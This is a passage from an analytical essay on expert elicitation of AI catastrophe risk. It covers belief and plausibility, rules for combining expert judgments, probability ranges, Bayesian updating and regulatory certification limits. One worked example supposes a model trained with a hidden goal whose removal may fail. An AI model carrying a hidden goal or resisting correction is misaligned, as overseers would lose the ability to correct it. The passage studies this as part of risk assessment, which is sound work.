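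Separating belief from probability could change how we read disagreements. Lohn cites a study in which a concerned group put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25% and a skeptical group at 0.1%. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the skeptics also had strong evidence against it (0.4995) and the concerned group had almost none (0.0015). Lohn doesn't claim that the groups actually held these beliefs. Their written arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ, but nobody asked the questions that would show by how much.

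Combining such judgments is harder. Suppose two experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. Multiplying their judgments gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, and the remaining 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71 ≈ 0.04. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

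| What the analyst assumes about the rest of each expert's certainty | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is all ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| It is all evidence against | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| It is all evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |
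| As above, and both experts used the same evidence | Logarithmic pool | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The same two statements can give a belief from 0.03 to 0.32 and a plausibility from 0.04 to 1. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming. Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume independent evidence, which AI experts mostly don't have.

A simpler alternative is to ask experts for a range for each probability instead of an exact value. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows this, and Kriegler and colleagues used such ranges for climate tipping points. If the true conditional probabilities lie within the four ranges in the simulation, the result must lie between the product of the lower limits (0.08%) and the product of the upper limits (17%). This calculation needs no assumption about correlation. But as chains get longer,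 the resulting range soon becomes too wide to be useful. Ten steps with ranges of 0.3 to 0.6 give a total between 0.0006% and 0.6%, so the upper limit is about 1,000 times the lower one.

Defenders of probability reply that a decision has to weigh costs against benefits however little anyone knows. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion in damage. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the risk is above 1%. A range of 0.08% to 17% includes values on both sides of that threshold, but the government must still decide. Buying the safeguard treats the risk as above 1%, and not buying it treats the risk as below 1%. The government could adopt a rule such as "act on the upper limit", but that rule would also justify spending on any danger nobody understands, because complete ignorance gives every such danger a belief of 0 and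 a plausibility of 1.

Ranges are also harder to score. An expert who always answers "0 to 1" is never wrong, so a scoring rule has to penalize wide ranges, and someone has to choose how heavily. The Brier score for a single probability doesn't require that choice. Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, partly because analysts have had less practice with them, but his main aim is to communicate risk better.

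The reply seems right about decisions and Lohn about communication. A panel can ask for a probability and then ask his two extra questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers would take little effort to collect, and they would show whether an expert's 0.20 for H rests on studies of past emergencies or on very little evidence.

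### Updating the estimate

Touzet and colleagues recommend treating elicited probabilities as a starting point for Bayesian updating. Workshop participants whom Jackson and colleagues consulted generally wanted updates when important new evidence appears, rather than only on a fixed schedule. They also suggested listing the assumptions behind each estimate, so that the model's maintainers can see which assumptions a new result affects.

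When a condition comes true, the analyst replaces its probability with 1. If C happens, the illustrative 1.2% becomes 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 1.5%, and the whole-chain average for Ines, Jonas and Petra rises from 3.8% to 4.7% as Petra's estimates gain weight. If M then happens, the two figures become 6% and 17.5%. The panel should also meet again at that point, because M will come with details that nobody specified when the panel answered questions about it.

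A new benchmark record is mostly evidence about C. Even being certain of C could raise the estimate only from 1.2% to 1.5%, so a large jump after a benchmark result would need a further argument about M, F or H. SaferAI's curves give new values directly, but only until AI systems solve the hardest task on them.

A trial needs Bayes' rule. Suppose researchers train a hidden goal into a model and then try to remove it, and count the trial as a success if they remove it in at least 90% of runs. Before the results arrive, the analyst asks the panel how likely success is in two kinds of world. Suppose the panel says 0.4 if correction would fail in the real pathway (F) and 0.8 if it would work. F starts at 0.30. If the trial succeeds,

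P(F | success) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.68 = 0.18

and the pathway falls from 1.2% to 0.7%. If the trial fails,

P(F | failure) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.56

and the pathway rises to about 2.3%. The panel expected success with probability 0.68, and weighting the two possible answers by their probabilities gives back the original 0.30. If the weighted average were anything else, there would be a mistake in the calculation.

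The figures 0.4 and 0.8 reflect how relevant the experts think the trial is. An expert who thinks laboratory results are no evidence about deployed systems would give the same number twice, and the estimate for F would not change. Asking for both figures before the trial stops experts from dismissing it as irrelevant because they dislike its result. The calculation also assumes that the trial is evidence only about F. If success suggests that alignment is easier than the panel thought, P(M|C) should fall as well. If the experts revise their answers after reading about the trial, applying Bayes' rule to the revised answers would count the trial twice.

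### Which decisions the estimate can support

An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can still show which of two safeguards is better. If one halves F and the other cuts H by a third, the first leaves 50% of the pathway's risk and the second leaves 67%, whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, because the uncertain factors cancel. This holds only if the safeguards' effects are well estimated and are causal rather than correlational. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models, which may give different estimates of total damage but rank the interventions in the same order. Such agreement is reassuring unless the models share the assumption that produces the ranking.

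Rough estimates can also guide research toward H or M and show that a risk deserves attention. A range of 0.1% to 10% justifies an emergency plan that would be worth having even at 0.01%. But the range is too wide to settle whether to buy the $5 billion safeguard, because it includes values on both sides of the 1% break-even point.

A panel on AI catastrophe also can't certify that a risk is below a strict limit. Murray and colleagues note that American aviation rules set such a limit, requiring failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A panel can't support a claim like that partly because its model leaves out some pathways. Jackson and colleagues point out that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds for this reason. A lower bound can be evidence that a company has exceeded a limit, since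 one pathway above the limit is enough, but it can't show that the company is within the limit, because the risk may lie in a pathway nobody modeled.

Possible errors in the model limit how low a risk an analyst can credibly certify. Suppose a panel calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that makes the real risk one in 1,000. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the calculated risk. More precise estimates of the steps already in the model would not reduce this contribution. A regulator who needs assurance at the one-in-a-million level has to add fixed requirements like those for nuclear reactors.
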